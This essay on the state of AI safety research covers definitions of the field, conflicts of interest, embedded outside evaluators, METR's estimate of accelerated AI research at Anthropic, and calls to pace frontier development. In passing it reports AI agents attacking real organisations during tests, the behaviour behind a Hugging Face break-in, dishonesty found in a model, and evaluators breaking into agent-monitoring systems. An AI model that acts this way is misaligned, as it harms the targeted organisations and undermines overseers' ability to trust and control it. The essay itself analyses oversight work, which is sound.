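Respondents generally agreed that experiments, interviews and surveys provide valuable evidence about harm. But technical researchers valued these methods less than other respondents did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. The greatest obstacle to using these methods was a lack of time, money and access to participants. One interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric". Many interviewees had some experience of research on people, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than the field as a whole.

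The neglect matters even for the technical programmes, because containment depends on whether staff notice a bad command, resist persuasion and stop a suspicious run in time. Suppose the agent that runs a company's servers has to ask an employee before it deletes anything. A computer scientist can show that the agent cannot get around the request, but researchers would have to study employees to learn whether they still read the requests after approving 500 harmless ones.

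### What counts as AI safety?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems belongs to AI safety. Most safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many of them apply a narrower one in practice, under which work on biased hiring software, misinformation or surveillance is marginal or does not count.

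One narrower definition limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Another defines it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that keeps aircraft and reactors from failing. This second definition suits containment well but leaves little room for philosophical work on fairness or proposals about laws, both of which Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as safety research. They recommend judging every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, regardless of how it is classified.

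The argument over how to define AI safety matters because the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whose projects get funded and whom governments consult. Under the broad definition, for instance, researchers who study bias would have had a stronger claim to a place in Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not focus on bias.

The broad definition also has a weakness, because it depends on what a project *aims* to do, and a company can describe almost any improvement as an attempt to reduce harm. The "Safetywashing" study showed how easily ordinary progress can pass for progress in safety. The definition is also a poor guide to how much work people are doing on a particular danger. Adding all ethics research raises safety's share of papers from 2.8% to 6.3% but doesn't increase the number of people working on sandboxes.

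Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the better case about the name of the field. A person refused a loan by faulty software has been harmed by an AI system, and it would be odd to say that preventing such harm is unrelated to safety. But funders also need narrower categories. Someone judging whether the world is doing enough to contain AI agents needs to count work on containment separately.

### Do worries about the future crowd out present harms?

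Roytburg and Miller call the best-known criticism of the field the *distraction argument*. Critics say that talent, money and attention are limited, and that work on unlikely future catastrophes diverts them from people AI is harming now, who were often already badly treated. In their view, those people are being told to wait until researchers have dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

Conference papers offer little sign that safety has displaced ethics. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. The critics have better evidence on money and political attention, which paper counts measure poorly. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts faulted the first government institutes for neglecting fairness and bias, and the British institute later dropped bias altogether.

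Some engineers reply that the demand for a "just" system may be right, but that they can't work out from it what to change in the training data or the code. Roytburg and Miller call this the *scoping argument*. It is a fair complaint about vague recommendations but a weak defence of the safety field, which also has trouble defining "harmless" in a way an engineer can check.

A better reply is that loss of control is no longer only a future problem. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real organisations during tests. Recognising the harm to a company whose servers they entered does not require a theory of superintelligence. The two kinds of work also need many of the same tools. If a bank's model refuses a loan, a researcher who suspects discrimination and one who suspects that the model is hiding its reasons both want to see how it reached the decision.

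Shared tools do not remove every conflict. A foundation with one grant may have to choose between checking a benefits system that is cutting people off today and testing a container for a model that does not exist yet. The benefits system does certain but limited harm, while a container failure might be very unlikely but far worse. Reasonable people will weigh these harms differently, and calling one project "safety" does not show that it should get the grant.

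### Developers that judge their own models

A developer's safety researchers have a conflict of interest because their employer profits from releasing the models they examine. If they own shares in the company, a finding that delays a release may also make them poorer. This conflict can affect results even if nobody lies. Researchers can run another test when a result is bad and stop when it is good, and managers can choose the more reassuring of two accurate sentences.

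Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

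The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt. This doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

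Keeping safety researchers inside the companies still has advantages. Researchers there know the systems best and can fix a fault before anyone outside hears of it. They also do not always side with their employer's short-term interest, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. But outsiders see only the decisions a company announces, so they cannot tell how often managers ignored researchers' warnings.

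### Outside evaluators move in

Until recently, outside evaluators could do little about this. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often had days rather than weeks and usually only *black-box* access, meaning they could question a model and read its answers but not look inside it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

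Short tests from the outside are likely to miss dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for increasingly risky models. The lowest gives evaluators black-box access and very little information. The next lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and learn a good deal about how the developer built it. The highest lets them examine everything inside the model and train it further, for instance to find out whether it is hiding an ability.

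Even complete access to a finished model comes too late for some dangers. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, when no outsider was examining the model. Apollo, which hopes to do this work itself, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

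In October, Anthropic began to give a team from METR employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR staff have desks and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require it to remove sensitive information from them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

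OpenAI, which had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Outsiders with this sort of access have found weaknesses. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, another METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. But every evaluator with inside knowledge is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained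 nothing sensitive.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no payment from the companies but does accept free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. A few dozen people can hardly keep watch over a company with thousands of employees. Above all, Anthropic lets METR in voluntarily and could end its access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

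Gyges is right about the last point, and it makes the comparison with bank supervisors used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quite misleading. The argument about money is weaker. Gyges suspects that $10 million reached METR from Coefficient Giving through a RAND programme, but admits having no proof that anyone intended this. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it has also looked less convincing since November, when METR published its view that Anthropic's own risk report had understated how fast the company's research was going.

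Publication limits are a more immediate problem. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before it was published. METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a conclusion rested on withheld evidence. That is much better than saying nothing about the omissions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

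Anthropic said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, but a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would say the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report. A committee could then read the evidence in private without the company's permission.

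### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment was the first large test of what employee-like access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

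The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR could not tell whether this last difference arises because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

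METR's tentative guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was more confident that extra computing power did not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot check it.

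A doubling is more likely than not, given what METR saw and that its team had not expected a large effect. The public evidence alone supports only the weaker claim that progress has probably sped up.

### Does safety work speed up as well?

METR's estimate concerns what models can do, and safety research may not be moving at the same pace. If capabilities research ran at twice its old speed for two years and safety research at one and a half times, capabilities would advance by four years' worth of work at the old rate and safety by three. Safety research would fall behind even though it was progressing faster than before.

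Some safety work has clearly become much faster. AI agents are good at tasks with a checkable answer, and formal verification has many of these, as the quick proofs about the xv6 kernel showed. Agents can also search for bugs in a sandbox or try thousands of attacks on a monitor. AI systems have also repaired alignment failures that people had already described well.

Other parts of the work have no answer that a computer can check. Somebody has to decide which harms a specification should cover, what an attacker might want and whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough. An AI can help with all of these decisions, but its help is worth less if nobody can be sure of its aims. The dishonesty that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would be a serious fault in a research assistant reporting on the safety of its successor.

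Some safety measures also take a fixed amount of time. A study of how a company's staff behave after six months of working with an agent takes at least six months. If a new generation of models arrives every three months instead of every six, the study will end two generations after the model it started with.

Companies can influence the balance between safety and capability research, because they decide how much of their computing power and how many of their AI agents work on safety. The result would be hard to measure. An index of safety like Anthropic's index of capability would have to combine many safety tests, and many existing ones mostly measure capability. Safety research is probably speeding up less than capability research, but this is a judgement based on the kind of work it involves, and no one has yet measured it.

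### The letter on pacing

Employees of the leading companies had raised the same worry before METR published its figures. On 28 July 2026 they released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 by the next day.

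The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI, as a company, supported the proposed effort.

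They asked for tools because they believed that any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer a careful pace to a reckless race. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it gains a lead over a careful rival and keeps up with a reckless one, so both race. A promise to slow down helps only if each can check that the other is keeping it.

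In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called embedding evaluators in every leading company the key step in making such promises verifiable. The evaluators could watch training runs that no outsider would otherwise know about. They would need more freedom to publish or report to governments than they have now, because a rival will not slow down because of a report that omits its evidence.

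### The charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, admit outside testers and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

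*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulators to serve its own interests rather than the public's. It is reasonable to suspect this here, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for risk assessments and outside testers that might ruin a small competitor. Safety rules could also give a few companies an excuse to keep their models closed, or prevent competitors from catching up with them.

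Parts of the plan don't fit this explanation well. The waiting period would most disadvantage the companies with the strongest models, currently a handful including Anthropic, because they could otherwise use those models at once. Many of the people who signed the July letter own shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt. In 1993, when there was no industry to protect, Vernor Vinge had already made the letter's central claim that whoever slows down first loses out to competitors.

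Gyges worries about the opposite danger, that companies will offer voluntary oversight to keep governments from imposing real oversight. Both criticisms are about who controls the rules. Lawmakers could address much of Sacks's objection by exempting developers whose models are well behind the best, and much of Gyges's by having the government choose the evaluators, pay them and decide what they may publish.
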